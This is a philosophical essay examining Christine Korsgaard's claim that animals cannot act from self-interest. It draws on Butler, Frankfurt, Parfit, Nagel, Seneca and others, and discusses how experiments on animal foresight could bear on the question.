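# Self-interest without a conception of one's long-term good

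## The claim that animals cannot be self-interested, and how it could be tested

Philosophers usually use "self-interest" to mean a motive, which was once called prudence. A person acts from self-interest when she does something because she thinks it is good for her on the whole. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, thinks other animals never act from this motive, because it depends on thoughts they do not seem able to have. Many people suppose that animals act from self-interest all the time, since they spend most of the day feeding themselves, keeping out of danger and looking for mates. On Korsgaard's view, an animal may look after itself very well in these ways without acting from self-interest.

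Korsgaard made the claim in a dispute with the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), de Waal attacked what he called Veneer Theory, the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish and brutish human nature. He traced this view to the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had compared humanity to a gardener struggling to keep down the weeds. He contrasted it with Charles Darwin's idea that morality grows out of social instincts that people share with other animals. The book began as lectures at Princeton in November 2003 and includes replies by the philosophers Korsgaard, Philip Kitcher and Peter Singer, and by the science writer Robert Wright.

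Korsgaard called Veneer Theory "rather silly" and wanted to put it aside. Galindo (2022), in *Primatologists and Philosophers Debate on the Question of the Origin of Morality*, divides her case against it into four objections. Korsgaard argued that nobody has established that pursuing one's own best interests is a principle of practical reason, and that people do not live by it anyway. She also argued that humans are too social to separate their own interests easily from everyone else's. Someone who wants to be the world's greatest ballerina, for example, can hardly want to be the only one. A third objection is that moral standards are mostly ways of treating people that we find natural and welcome. The last is that the other animals are not self-interested. If that is true, humans did not inherit a self-interested nature for morality to cover up.

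### Korsgaard's passage

Galindo reproduces Korsgaard's short passage inside a dialogue he wrote. A proponent speaks for her and an opponent asks questions and grants points, so the reader has to separate her words from his.

She calls it absurd to think that self-interest motivates nonhuman animals. The concept of your own best interests, supposing that it makes sense, requires "a kind of grip on the future" and "an ability to calculate", and animals appear to have neither. She adds that you can act for the sake of your best interests only if "the abstract conception of your overall or long-term good" can motivate you, so merely having that conception is not enough. She concludes that the idea of self-interest seems out of place when we think about how animals act.

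She does not say that animals are machines or that they act blindly, and she is not inclined to deny that intelligent animals do things on purpose. But she would expect their purposes to be "local and concrete", not aimed at what is best for the animal on the whole. Borrowing a word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, she calls animals wanton: "they act on the instinct or desire or emotion that comes uppermost". In Frankfurt's usage, a wanton does not care which of its desires moves it. Cavalieri (2007), in *A Critical Notice on a Book on Primates and Philosophers*, describes a wanton as a being with no second-order mechanism for discriminating among its motivations. Kitcher, in his own reply to de Waal, took much the same view of chimpanzees.

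Korsgaard allows that learning and experience may change the order of an animal's desires, so that a different one comes first, and that the prospect of punishment may dampen an appetite until the animal holds back from satisfying it. She regards this as different from calculating what is in your best interests and being moved by a conception of your long-term good. This concession is important because it already covers the most familiar evidence anyone would bring against her, so a dog that has learned to leave the roast alone is not a counterexample.

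Galindo's version differs from Korsgaard's in two ways. In his diagram, he marks as absurd the requirement that a self-interested agent be moved by an abstract conception of its good. Korsgaard accepts that requirement and treats as absurd the belief that animals have such a motive. Galindo's imaginary opponent also concedes, without argument, that animals lack both a grasp of the future and the ability to calculate. Korsgaard is more guarded, saying that these capacities do not *appear* to be available to animals and that she would *expect* their purposes to be local. These are confident guesses about what animals can do, and observation could support or undermine them.

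Korsgaard argues that a creature is self-interested only if it can grasp the future, calculate, and be motivated by a conception of its long-term good. Showing that apes anticipate tomorrow's hunger would undermine one ground for her conclusion but would not refute it, because apes might still lack the other two capacities. An experiment could refute it only by finding an animal that has all three. The other way to challenge her is to argue on philosophical grounds that self-interest requires less than she says.

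De Waal had made a similar distinction himself. In *Morality and the Social Instincts*, the printed text of his lectures, de Waal (2005) wrote that selfishness implies an intention to serve oneself and so some knowledge of what one stands to gain. A vine that smothers a tree serves itself, but it can be called selfish only as a metaphor. According to SIUE's *De Waal notes*, a university course handout on the book, he sorted altruism in a similar way in his response to the commentators. Functional altruism leaves the agent worse off and benefits the recipient, whatever lies behind it, and occurs even in bacteria. Motivational altruism comes from concern for the recipient. In intentional altruism, the agent intends the recipient to benefit, and de Waal thought apes, humans and possibly a few other animals were capable of this. He thought the same divisions would apply to selfishness.

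De Waal and Korsgaard agree that benefiting oneself is not enough to count as selfish, but they differ over what the agent must have in mind. De Waal requires the agent to know what a particular act will bring. By his standard, an ape that groomed a companion to get a share of its food would be selfish, while by Korsgaard's it would only have one more local and concrete purpose. Some of the disagreement over whether animals are self-interested comes from this difference in standards, and no experiment will settle that part.

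### Having interests and acting for them

The word "interest" also causes confusion, because people use it both for what is good for a creature and for what the creature wants. Staying away from a hot stove is good for a dog even if the dog wants to touch it.

A dog has a *welfare interest* in keeping its paws off a hot stove because a burn is bad for it, whether or not it wants to avoid burns or is able to learn that stoves cause them. If meat is frying on the stove and the dog wants it, the dog also has a *preference interest* in getting at the meat. The two interests then conflict. After one bad burn they may come to agree, since the dog now dislikes the stove as well.

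Suppose the dog stays away. It is then *acting in line with its interest*, which means only that its behavior in fact benefits it, whatever its motive. The hiss of the pan may frighten it, its owner may have shouted at it last week, or it may prefer the sofa. To be *acting for the sake of its interest*, the dog would have to stay away because the thought that this is good for it, on the whole, moves it to do so. This is prudence, which Korsgaard denies to animals.

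A dog that keeps off the stove in order not to get hurt falls between the last two cases. It has a purpose that concerns itself, and achieving that purpose is good for it. But its aim is to avoid a pain, and it need have no view about how avoiding this pain fits with the rest of what is good for it. A person who pulls her hand out of scalding water is in the same position, and we would not normally praise her prudence.

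Korsgaard draws the equivalent distinction for morality in a later lecture, *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010). She argues that biologists who find the rudiments of morality in animal altruism overlook normative self-government, her term for the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that you ought to do it. She locates this capacity in the form of the motive and not merely in its content. Two creatures can give the same help to the same companion while only one of them helps because it thinks it should, just as two dogs can avoid the same stove from different motives.

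The claim that animals cannot act for the sake of their interests does not imply that they have none. Korsgaard herself is emphatic that animals have interests, and *Precis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) identifies a creature's good with its functioning well.

### Three levels of motive

There are three levels of motive between a dog fleeing a hissing pan and a person planning her retirement. Each level gives a different prediction about what would change an animal's behavior.

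At the level of *local desire*, the animal wants particular things, such as food or safety, and its present state and surroundings determine which want is strongest. The dog wants meat when it is hungry and smells meat, and it fears the stove when it sees the stove. Hunger comes and goes, but a given thing becomes more or less attractive or frightening only through experience of consequences, such as a burn, a scolding, or many visits on which nothing bad happened. If the owner permanently disconnects the stove, a dog at this level will keep avoiding it until it happens to find the metal cold. Korsgaard grants animals this level of desire, and her remark about punishment is consistent with it, however punishment works.

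*Specific foresight* is the ability to represent a particular future need or event and act on it now. The prediction is that an animal with this ability will provide for a particular need it does not yet feel, without having been trained to perform that act. Suppose the owner shuts the dog in an unheated hallway each night, and its blanket lies beside the stove. One evening the dog carries the blanket into the hallway before the door closes. This would be strong evidence of specific foresight only if the dog was not cold at the time, nobody had rewarded it for carrying the blanket there, and dogs have no inborn habit of moving their bedding at dusk. The evidence would be stronger if the dog left its bone behind, because its choice of the blanket would then fit the need for warmth.

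Such a dog would have some grasp of the future, though perhaps a narrow one. The philosopher Susan Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that are specific and bound to a context, even though they lack full conceptual abilities. A dog might foresee cold nights but not that it will be hungry tomorrow. Its aim, a warm night, would still be as local and concrete as anything on Korsgaard's list, except that it lies in the future.

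An *overall conception* is a representation of one's good across different needs and times that can itself motivate. Every animal makes trade-offs of a sort, but these don't require such a conception. A hungry, frightened dog in front of the stove feels both desire for the meat and fear, and the stronger feeling wins. An animal would show signs of an overall conception if it weighed different needs by how much they matter over time, including needs it does not feel at present, and then revised its desires in that light.

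Suppose the dog learned that it would be alone in the house for three days with a single bowl of food. A prudent dog would eat less today and save some of its strength. It would also take fewer risks around the stove, since a burned paw would be worse with nobody there to treat it. This one piece of news would make the meat in the pan less tempting and change several choices together, including some the dog had never faced before. An experimenter would have great trouble giving a dog this news, which makes this level much harder to test than the others. The difficulty comes as much from the dog's lack of language as from any lack of prudence.

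### What behavior can and cannot settle

On most days all three kinds of dog do the same thing: they stay off the stove. Watching them do it tells an observer almost nothing about which kind of dog is in the kitchen. The point can be put in terms of probability. An observation E favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that E is more likely if the first is true, and the measure of this is the ratio

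P(E | overall conception) / P(E | local desire only).

If a prudent dog and a merely frightened dog would each avoid the stove 95 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing a dog avoid the stove doesn't change the odds that it is prudent rather than merely frightened. A thousand such observations wouldn't change them either.

Wright, in his comment on de Waal, gave a general reason to expect ratios near 1 for behavior that benefits the animal. According to the SIUE notes, he argued that natural selection shaped many emotions to stand in for strategic calculation, so an animal that follows its feelings will often do what a good strategist would have advised. Fear of heat, for example, protects the animal quickly and with little effort. Wright concluded that we should describe animals in emotional terms and not attribute planning to them unless something forces us to.

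Cavalieri objects that if emotion suffices, conscious strategy should be redundant in humans too. Wright answers that people need strategy because they have language in which to discuss their plans and explain themselves, but she thinks this only postpones the difficulty without resolving it. She sees his argument as a version of Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal psychology against explaining behavior by a higher capacity when a lower one will do. De Waal's rival rule is that when closely related species act alike, the mental processes behind their behavior are probably alike too. This rule supports a human sort of explanation more strongly for an ape than for a dog. Both rules give researchers a starting point when evidence is lacking, but neither is evidence about what motivated a particular animal.

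The useful tests are those in which an animal's present desire and its later need favour different choices, and past rewards have not trained it to make the right one. Success in such a test is some evidence that the animal can be self-interested. Failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because an animal can fail for many other reasons. For example, it may not have understood the apparatus or wanted the reward, or it may have had the relevant thought but acted on impulse.

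Passing a difficult test can be much stronger evidence for foresight than failing it is against foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal with foresight would pass 30 percent of the time, and that an animal without it would pass 5 percent of the time by luck. A pass multiplies the odds in favor of foresight by six (0.30/0.05). A failure multiplies them by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95), which lowers an initial estimate of 50 percent to about 42 percent. Failures are strong evidence only when there is good reason to think that a capable animal would have passed. If capable animals passed 95 percent of the time, one failure would cut the odds to about a twentieth. Repeating a flawed test does not help much, since whatever made a capable animal fail the first time will probably make it fail again.

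The same point applies to human beings, and Korsgaard supplies an example. Against the idea that people pursue their own best interests, she cites Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, who observed that men daily and hourly sacrifice their greatest known interest to curiosity, love, hatred or any passing inclination. These people would have repeatedly failed a behavioral test of prudence, yet they had a conception of their own good, because the interest they sacrificed was known to them.

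## Arguments about what acting from self-interest requires

Korsgaard's short passage on animals is easier to test with its claims laid out one at a time:

1. A creature acts from self-interest only if it acts for the sake of its own best interests.
2. It can act for the sake of its best interests only if an abstract conception of its overall or long-term good can motivate it.
3. Having that conception takes a grip on the future and an ability to calculate.
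4. Nonhuman animals appear to have neither.
5. Nonhuman animals are wantons, which act on whatever instinct, desire or emotion comes uppermost.
6. Therefore, nonhuman animals do not act from self-interest.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to reach the conclusion, but premise 5 would matter if premise 4 were false. If some ape could foresee and calculate, Korsgaard could still say that it is a wanton, and that wantons are never moved by a conception of their long-term good. She may not have meant premise 5 to serve this purpose. In Galindo's reconstruction, it comes after the conclusion, as part of her answer to someone who asks whether she denies that animals do things on purpose. But nothing else in the passage supports the claim that animals would lack the motive even if they had the abilities.

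Experiments can test premise 4. Whether the other premises are true depends at least partly on what we should mean by self-interest, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

### Butler on hunger and self-love

Premise 1 relies on a distinction between self-interest and desire that goes back to Butler, whom Korsgaard quotes on human imprudence. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler separated self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from what he called particular passions, such as hunger, resentment, curiosity and ambition. Each passion is a desire for some outside thing, such as food or honor. A person acting from self-love wants outside things only as a means to happiness, while a person acting from a passion wants the thing itself.

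To show that the passions are desires for things, Butler compared eating food with swallowing a stone. We enjoy the food more only because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, he reasoned, the appetite cannot simply be a desire for the pleasure.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, argue in *Unto Others* (1998) that this does not follow. A person might have an appetite for food because she wants pleasure and has found that food provides it. Their objection is fair if the argument is aimed at hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. It matters less for the question about animals. Even if a hungry woman wants the pleasure of eating bread, she wants that particular pleasure now, and she can want it without thinking about what is good for her on the whole.

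So when she eats the loaf out of hunger, her action is not self-interested in Butler's sense, although it benefits her. We satisfy a passion by getting its object, he wrote, "no matter whether it be, or be not, upon the whole, our interest". She would have been just as hungry if bread were bad for her. Butler adds that a man who hated himself would still feel the pain of hunger, as he would the pain of gout. People who had never been persuaded that life is worth having would still get hungry and eat, and so would keep themselves alive without having that end in view. Butler thought that Providence had arranged this, whereas a biologist today would credit natural selection.

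Self-love can also lead someone to eat. A woman recovering from an illness may have no appetite but make herself finish a bowl of soup because she needs her strength. An observer could easily mistake her motive for hunger. Butler admits that the two motives often mix, and that we often cannot tell how much of an action, even our own, comes from self-love. In his clear cases, only one of the motives is present. If a man rushes into certain ruin to satisfy a present desire, nobody would call his motive self-love. If another man works hard for a promised reward without knowing what it will be, his motive must be self-love, because he has no particular object to desire. The second case would make a very good experiment with animals, but nobody can promise an animal a reward without showing it what the reward is.

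Someone might reply that an animal that eats because it is hungry must be acting from self-interest, since the hunger is its own and satisfying it pleases only the animal. Butler's answer was that every desire belongs to whoever has it, so on this way of speaking every creature always acts from self-love. We would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly considers his own advantage and a man who ruins himself for revenge. Butler did not much mind the wording, and suggested that people who insisted on calling every motive selfish could call self-love "cool" selfishness and the rest "passionate" selfishness. The hungry animal is selfish in the passionate sense, which Korsgaard need not deny.

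Butler gives less support to premises 2 and 3. He thought that self-love requires a creature to reflect on itself and its own happiness, and Korsgaard could agree. But he also held that people pursue their happiness "whether we have, or have not, a distinct particular perception what it is". The woman with the soup only has to think that eating will do her good. She need not add anything up or compare the soup with other things she might do that evening. Korsgaard can rightly say that working out one's *best* interests takes some comparison, but a person can surely act for her own good without knowing what would be best for her. If self-interest includes cases like the soup, it does not require calculation.

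Butler wrote that animals obey their instincts and that he saw no reason to think anything in their nature called for a different rule. He based this on "all observations we are able to make upon them". The capacity he expressly reserved for humans in that passage was reflection or conscience, by which we approve or disapprove of our own motives. Frankfurt later thought wantons lack a similar capacity.

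### What a wanton can do

Frankfurt introduced the wanton in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), where he tried to explain what makes someone a person. He begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. People also have desires about their desires. For example, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A wanton has first-order desires but no second-order volitions.

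His example is two drug addicts who are equally addicted and equally unable to resist. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, something happens that he did not want, although he also wanted the drug. The other addict is a wanton. He may also have conflicting desires, perhaps because of conditioning, but he does not care which one wins. If the drug is hard to get, he may think carefully about how to get it.

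Frankfurt counts all very young children and every nonhuman animal that has desires as wantons, though he does not argue for this at length. A wanton may delay acting because its desires conflict or because it is deliberating. It may have "rational faculties of a high order" and use them to work out how to get what it wants. Frankfurt remarks that members of some other species appear to deliberate and to make decisions based on prior thought. A wanton burglar could therefore spend a year planning a robbery, saving for tools and studying the guards' routine. He would be a wanton because he never asked himself whether he wanted to be moved by greed.

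Premise 5 therefore does not support premise 4. Even if we knew that chimpanzees are wantons, we would not know whether they foresee tomorrow's hunger or can work out how to avoid it.

Premise 5 does not lead directly to the conclusion either. A desire that one's life should go well is a first-order desire, because it is about one's life. A man's strongest desire might be to live long and comfortably, so he eats sensibly, saves money and turns down dangerous work. One morning a passion for motorcycle racing replaces that desire, and he follows it without regret, since he never cared which desire he acted on. Until that morning, a conception of his long-term good did motivate him. Frankfurt does not discuss such a man, but nothing in his definition rules him out.

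Korsgaard might reply that prudence involves keeping one's desires in order. A prudent man who craves a cake wants not to be moved by the craving, and this already looks like a second-order volition. The reply is partly right. A creature that wanted its long-term good and could think about its own cravings would probably come to want not to be moved by some of them, and it would then no longer be a wanton. But a creature can do much of what prudence requires without thinking about its cravings. The man may simply predict that he will eat the cake if it stays in the house, and so throw it away. He can predict what he will do without judging his desire.

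A person can also have a second-order volition without a conception of his long-term good. The unwilling addict has such a volition, but he may hate his craving because it humiliates him, with no thought of his health in ten years' time. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions depend on reason, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will, but they don't depend on long-range planning.

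Korsgaard thus joins two separate conditions. The first is that a creature can represent its future good and act on it, and the second is that it cares which of its desires moves it. An animal could pass every test of planning and still fail the second condition, which would make it a wanton.

### Accounts that ask for something else

Other writers have set the standard for self-interest in different places, and most of them ask for less than premises 2 and 3.

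De Waal held that a selfish agent must intend to serve itself and know what it stands to gain. He was objecting to talk of selfish genes, which are only molecules and have no intentions. His definition works well for that purpose, but its implications for a hungry chimpanzee reaching for a fig are less clear. The chimpanzee intends to get the fig and knows that reaching will get it. De Waal's wording favors counting this as intending to serve itself, but then ordinary hunger is selfish and Butler's distinction disappears. If the chimpanzee must also think of the fig as good for it, de Waal's standard is much closer to Korsgaard's, although it still doesn't mention the long term.

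Sober and Wilson define egoism as the theory that all our ultimate desires are self-directed. A desire is instrumental when a person wants one thing to get another, such as a coin to buy coffee, and ultimate when she wants the thing for its own sake. A wish to escape pain this minute is as self-directed as a wish for a comfortable old age. So if the dog by the stove ultimately wants to avoid being burned, it has a self-directed ultimate desire. This is a perfectly good sense in which an animal could act from self-interest without any conception of its long-term good. The desire does not make the dog an egoist, because it may also ultimately want to keep its puppies safe, and one such desire is enough to refute egoism about that dog.

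In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared two theories about what people have reason to do. On the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever will make her life go best for her as a whole. The timing of a benefit makes no difference in itself, so relief from pain in forty years matters as much as the same relief today. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do whatever best fulfills her present desires. These desires can be about the future, but if she does not care now about her old age, the prospect of being comfortable then gives her no reason to save.

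Parfit's theories are about reasons, while Korsgaard is discussing motives, but his contrast is useful here. An animal that acts on its strongest present desire and chooses a sensible way to satisfy it does what the simplest present-aim theory recommends, so it is not irrational by that standard. Korsgaard's "overall or long-term good" belongs with the self-interest theory, which sets a high standard. Someone who looks after herself for the coming year and ignores everything beyond it falls well short of it. Most of us would call her short-sighted but would still say that she acted from self-interest.

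Thomas Nagel's account of prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is weaker than Korsgaard's requirement in some respects and stronger in others. Suppose a woman will be in Italy next month and will have a reason to speak Italian then. Nagel argues that she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently wants to, because the reason is not tied to the date on which she will need the language. A prudent person recognizes this, and that recognition can by itself move her to start learning.

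Nagel's traveler needs only one future need to act on, and does not have to survey her whole life or rank her needs. This brings his account close to specific foresight. But she must see herself as a single person who persists through time, and the present as only one moment among others that are equally real. The dog that carries its blanket into the cold hallway might not meet this condition, because its act may come from a present desire to be warm tonight. Nagel thinks prudence is more than a collection of present desires about the future. If it were only that, a person who happened to lack such desires today would have no reason to prepare for a need she knew was coming. A successful planning experiment would show that an animal acted on a future need, but it would not easily show whether a present desire or the recognition of a future reason moved the animal.

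### Two ancient views that ask for less

Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.7) that people call some animals practically wise, namely those with "a power of foresight with regard to their own life". The remark is sometimes useful to defenders of animal prudence, and it suggests that Greek speakers were willing to use the word for something like specific foresight. But Aristotle is reporting what people say, and his own definition, in chapter 5 of the same book, is more demanding. He defines practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself, with a view to living well in general, which he contrasts with deliberating about one part of life, such as health or strength. Elsewhere in the work he denies that animals make choices in his sense, which involves deliberation, and writes that they have no universal judgments, only imagination and memory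 of particular things. Given his definition, he would probably have sided with Korsgaard.

The Roman Stoic Seneca presents a more serious challenge in Letter 121, where he argues that every animal is aware of its own constitution and cares for it. He points out that animals use their limbs skillfully without lessons, and that a tortoise on its back struggles until it is on its feet again. He thinks the tortoise is in no pain but wants to return to its natural condition. He then considers the objection that no infant could understand the Stoic definition of a constitution, which is the ruling part of the soul standing in a certain relation to the body. Seneca answers that an infant knows its own constitution without knowing what a constitution is, just as an animal senses that it is an animal without knowing what an animal is.

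If this is right, a creature can care about its own condition without an abstract conception of it. Korsgaard accepts something similar in *Interacting with Animals*, where she writes that an organism that is aware of the world typically experiences its own condition as good or bad for itself, from its own point of view. In humans, for example, a feeling of being generally unwell can include hunger, tiredness and a sore throat, and it can make a person go to bed before she has formed any opinion about her health. The feeling covers several needs at once without abstract thought, so Premise 2 looks too strong in requiring that the conception be abstract.

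Seneca's case is weaker on the other parts of the premise. He argues that if I seek pleasure, I seek it for myself, so everything I do must come from concern for myself. Butler would reject this step, since wanting a pleasure that will be mine does not show that I want it out of concern for my own good. The tortoise may want only to be the right way up. And the feeling of being unwell sums up only one's present condition. Seneca himself thought that animals live almost entirely in the present. In Letter 124 he says that the future does not concern them, and that a horse remembers a road only when someone brings it to the start of it. So he holds that animals have self-concern but do not consider the long term, which leaves open whether a felt sense of one's own good could ever extend over time.

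### The habitual saver and the frightened patient

We can also test Korsgaard's requirement on human beings. Suppose a woman has saved a tenth of her wages every month since her first job because her mother did the same, and she never thinks about why. Her brother sees the dentist twice a year because he once had a toothache and is terrified of having another. Their friends would call them both prudent, but on Korsgaard's account neither is acting from self-interest. She saves out of habit and he sees the dentist out of fear of a particular pain, so neither is acting on a conception of their overall good.

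Her best reply is that their friends are describing how well the brother and sister look after themselves without asking what motivates them. Both act in line with their interest but not for its sake. The difference would show if circumstances changed. If prices began to rise so fast that cash savings lost most of their value within a year, a woman who saved for the sake of her future would look for something else to do with the money, while one who saved purely from habit would keep saving as before. Similarly, if the brother learned that he had a painless gum disease that would make him lose his teeth at seventy, his fear of toothache would give him no motive to have it treated.

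The reply is good, but the woman's case needs care. She may have taken up the habit because she thought it wise, and she may be ready to drop it once it stops doing her any good. Her conception of her own good would then be guiding her even in months when she never thinks about it. Butler would have accepted this, since he thought that self-love gets its influence from being constant and habitual, not from its strength. Korsgaard can count such a woman as self-interested, but only by allowing that a conception can motivate someone who is not thinking of it when she acts. Korsgaard would then have to allow the same for an animal, if there were evidence that the animal had the conception.

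A further defense can draw on Korsgaard (2004), whose *Fellow Creatures* distinguishes intelligence from rationality. An intelligent animal learns from experience. After a puppy has met a porcupine and a beehive, it sees both as things to avoid. A rational animal is also aware that it is afraid and that its fear inclines it to run, so it can ask itself whether it should. On this view, the frightened patient differs from the puppy even if fear moves them both, because he can consider whether toothache is worth worrying about. If he has done so and decided that his fear is useful to him, then he keeps his appointments partly for his own good after all.

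This allows many ordinary people to count as self-interested, but it changes the argument, which now depends on the ability to examine one's motives more than on foresight and calculation. Suppose an animal could foresee next winter, compare its needs and choose accordingly, but could not ask whether it ought to follow its inclinations. Under premises 2 and 3, it would seem to count as self-interested. On the view in *Fellow Creatures*, it would still be acting on instinct, a term Korsgaard uses broadly to include what an animal has learned. If this is why animals cannot be self-interested, most planning experiments have little to do with the question. Experimenters would need to find out whether animals can reflect on their own motives. Evidence of self-control would not be enough, since an animal can hold back from food without having any thought about its desire for the food.

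In a note to the lecture, Korsgaard says that it is an empirical question which creatures are rational, that other species may turn out to be rational, and that her distinctions may not be fine enough to fit the facts.

A second drawback of excluding both the woman with the savings and her brother is that acting from self-interest becomes fairly uncommon among humans too. Korsgaard would not be troubled by this, since she already thinks people rarely pursue their best interests. Parfit went further and argued that being purely self-interested can be bad for a person. He imagines a writer, Kate, who works herself to exhaustion because she cares so much about her books. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But if she stopped putting anything ahead of her own interests, her work would bore her and her life would go worse. A rational concern for her own good might therefore lead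 her to keep her current motives.

The difference between humans and animals then lies in what each can do on occasion, rather than in what each usually does. We accept that a person is capable of prudence even if she doesn't think about her long-term good every time she eats lunch, and it would be unfair to require more of a chimpanzee. One well-established case would be enough evidence that a chimpanzee has this capacity, even if it acted on hunger and fear for the rest of its life.

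The reply also weakens Korsgaard's case against Veneer Theory. Someone can believe that human nature is brutish under its moral surface without believing that our ancestors planned for their long-term good. Our ancestors need only have wanted food, mates and safety for themselves and been willing to hurt others to get them. Those are self-directed desires in Sober and Wilson's sense, and a wanton can have them. Butler offers the better answer to Veneer Theory. He observed that particular passions, such as the desire for esteem, lead people to benefit others as well as themselves.

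Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, finds a similar dispute over standards in the debate about whether animals are moral. He argues that the participants mostly agree about the data but disagree about what a creature must be able to do to count as moral. He recommends asking instead whether animals have particular, tightly defined psychological mechanisms. We can do the same for self-interest by asking separately whether an animal foresees a need, whether it weighs different needs over time, whether the result of that weighing motivates it, and whether it can reflect on its motives.

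## Arguments about whether a creature can have interests it cannot conceive

Korsgaard's claim is about what moves animals to act and leaves open what is good for them. Philosophers disagree about how much of its own good a creature must be able to grasp to have an interest in it, and they disagree most about long-term good. A cow surely has an interest in avoiding pain now, but it is less clear that it has an interest in the next ten years if it cannot conceive of them. If it has no such interest, it has no long-term good, and we could hardly expect it to act for one.

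### From desires to interests

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), argued that interests are made up of desires and strivings, including wishes, hopes, urges and aims. The Taj Mahal is valuable, but it has no interest in its own upkeep because it has no desires or strivings. A tree is a harder case, since it grows in a regular way and dies without water, but Feinberg denied that trees have interests. He held that such desires and aims involve something like belief or awareness, which trees lack and many animals have.

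This account need not limit an animal's interests to things it has thought about. A dog that loves to run has an interest in healthy joints, even if it has never thought about its joints.

The American philosopher Tom Regan distinguished preference interests from welfare interests in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), and thought that normal mammals more than a year old have both. He also pointed out that depriving an animal of something good can harm it even if it feels no pain, so a comfortable cage may harm an animal that has never known anything else. Regan regarded an untimely death as the greatest deprivation because it ends every chance of satisfaction, and he did not think an animal had to understand death to suffer this loss.

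R. G. Frey argued in *Interests and Rights* (1980) that animals have no interests in the morally relevant sense. Some things are good for a dog, but oil is also good for a tractor, and nobody thinks we owe tractors anything. Frey therefore looked for a stronger sense, in which having an interest in something means wanting it, and he argued that wanting requires belief. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible must believe that his collection lacks one. According to Frey, this belief is a belief that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. An animal without language cannot believe that a sentence is true, so he concluded that it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires or interests.

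The main reply to Frey is that beliefs do not have to be about sentences. Regan pointed out that children could never learn to speak if Frey were right. To learn the word "ball", a child must already believe that her mother is pointing at something, so she needs some beliefs before she has any sentences. It is also hard to see how people who speak different languages could share a belief if each believed only that a sentence in her own language was true. These arguments do not prove that dogs have beliefs, but they remove Frey's reason for saying that dogs could not have them, so a dog's behavior can count as evidence that it does.

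Frey's argument about belief also applies only to preference interests. It counts against a dog's welfare interests only if what is good for a dog is the same kind of thing as what is good for a tractor. Korsgaard has a theory of how the two differ.

### How animals come to have a good

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard begins with tools and machines. A knife is for cutting, so a good knife is sharp, and a whetstone is good for the knife because it keeps the blade sharp. She calls this the functional sense of "good for". Following Aristotle, she thinks living things also have a function, which is to keep themselves alive and reproduce. Rain is good for a plant because it helps the plant do this. Unlike the knife, the plant looks after itself, but neither has a point of view from which anything could be good or bad.

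An animal looks after itself by perceiving the world and acting on what it perceives. If a thirsty cow merely registered that there was water ahead, nothing would move it to walk there. It has to perceive the water as attractive, just as it has to perceive a wolf as frightening. The cow also feels its own condition as bad when it is thirsty and as good when it has drunk.

Drinking is good for the cow in the functional sense because it keeps the cow alive. The cow also goes after it for its own sake, which makes it what Korsgaard calls a final good. She concludes that final goods came into the world with animals, since an animal is a creature that makes its own well-functioning the end of its actions.

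On Korsgaard's view, a cow can be wrong about its own good, because pleasure is a perception of the good rather than the good itself, and perceptions can mislead. Humans, for example, evolved to crave salt and fat because both were often scarce, and where both are plentiful, the same cravings lead people to eat badly. Her theory therefore allows a welfare interest to conflict with a preference interest.

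Aging causes more trouble for the theory. Most animals weaken and die even if they escape every accident, and their deaths may help the species adapt. If an animal's good is to function as its kind functions, growing old and dying seem to be part of its good. Korsgaard answers that "good for me" refers to a self, a conscious subject whose point of view holds together over time. Aging may be good for the species without being good for that self. On this answer, an animal's good depends partly on how much of a self it has.

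Korsgaard thinks that animals have selves to varying degrees, and that learning and memory make a self more unified. A regularly beaten dog becomes fearful or aggressive, while a well-treated one becomes relaxed and confident. Past treatment changes how everything looks to the dog now, even if it doesn't remember any particular beating. Animals also acquire tastes, form friendships and return to the same burrow. As experience builds up, she thinks it makes more sense to say that an animal has a good or bad life, and not only a string of good or bad experiences. An animal with less of an ongoing self may lose less when it dies, though she admits to mixed feelings about this conclusion.

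None of this means that animals act from self-interest, since the cow only has to want the water. In a footnote, Korsgaard compares a fish that keeps biting at a piece of floating tinsel with a smarter fish that gives up once it finds that the tinsel is inedible. The smarter fish was trying to get something to eat, so it had a purpose, but one as local and concrete as those she allowed animals in her reply to de Waal. She can therefore say consistently that a cow has a good, and even a good life, but never acts for the sake of either.

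In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard sets one limit on what can be good for an animal. She writes that art and music are not good for animals that cannot appreciate them, and that these animals' lives are no worse without them. David Velleman, another American philosopher, applies a similar thought to an animal's life as a whole.

### Momentary and lifetime well-being

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, asks how a person's well-being at particular moments is related to the value of her whole life for her. The simplest answer is that the life's value is the sum of the moments:

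lifetime well-being = w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ,

where each w is how well she is doing at one time.

Velleman rejects the view that well-being is additive by comparing two imaginary lives. One starts in poverty and trouble and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, while the other starts happily and ends in misery. If the stages of the improving life scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those of the declining life 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, both would total 15, yet most people would probably think the improving life is better. Velleman does not insist that they are right. His argument requires only that their preference be reasonable, because if well-being were additive, simple arithmetic would show that they were mistaken.

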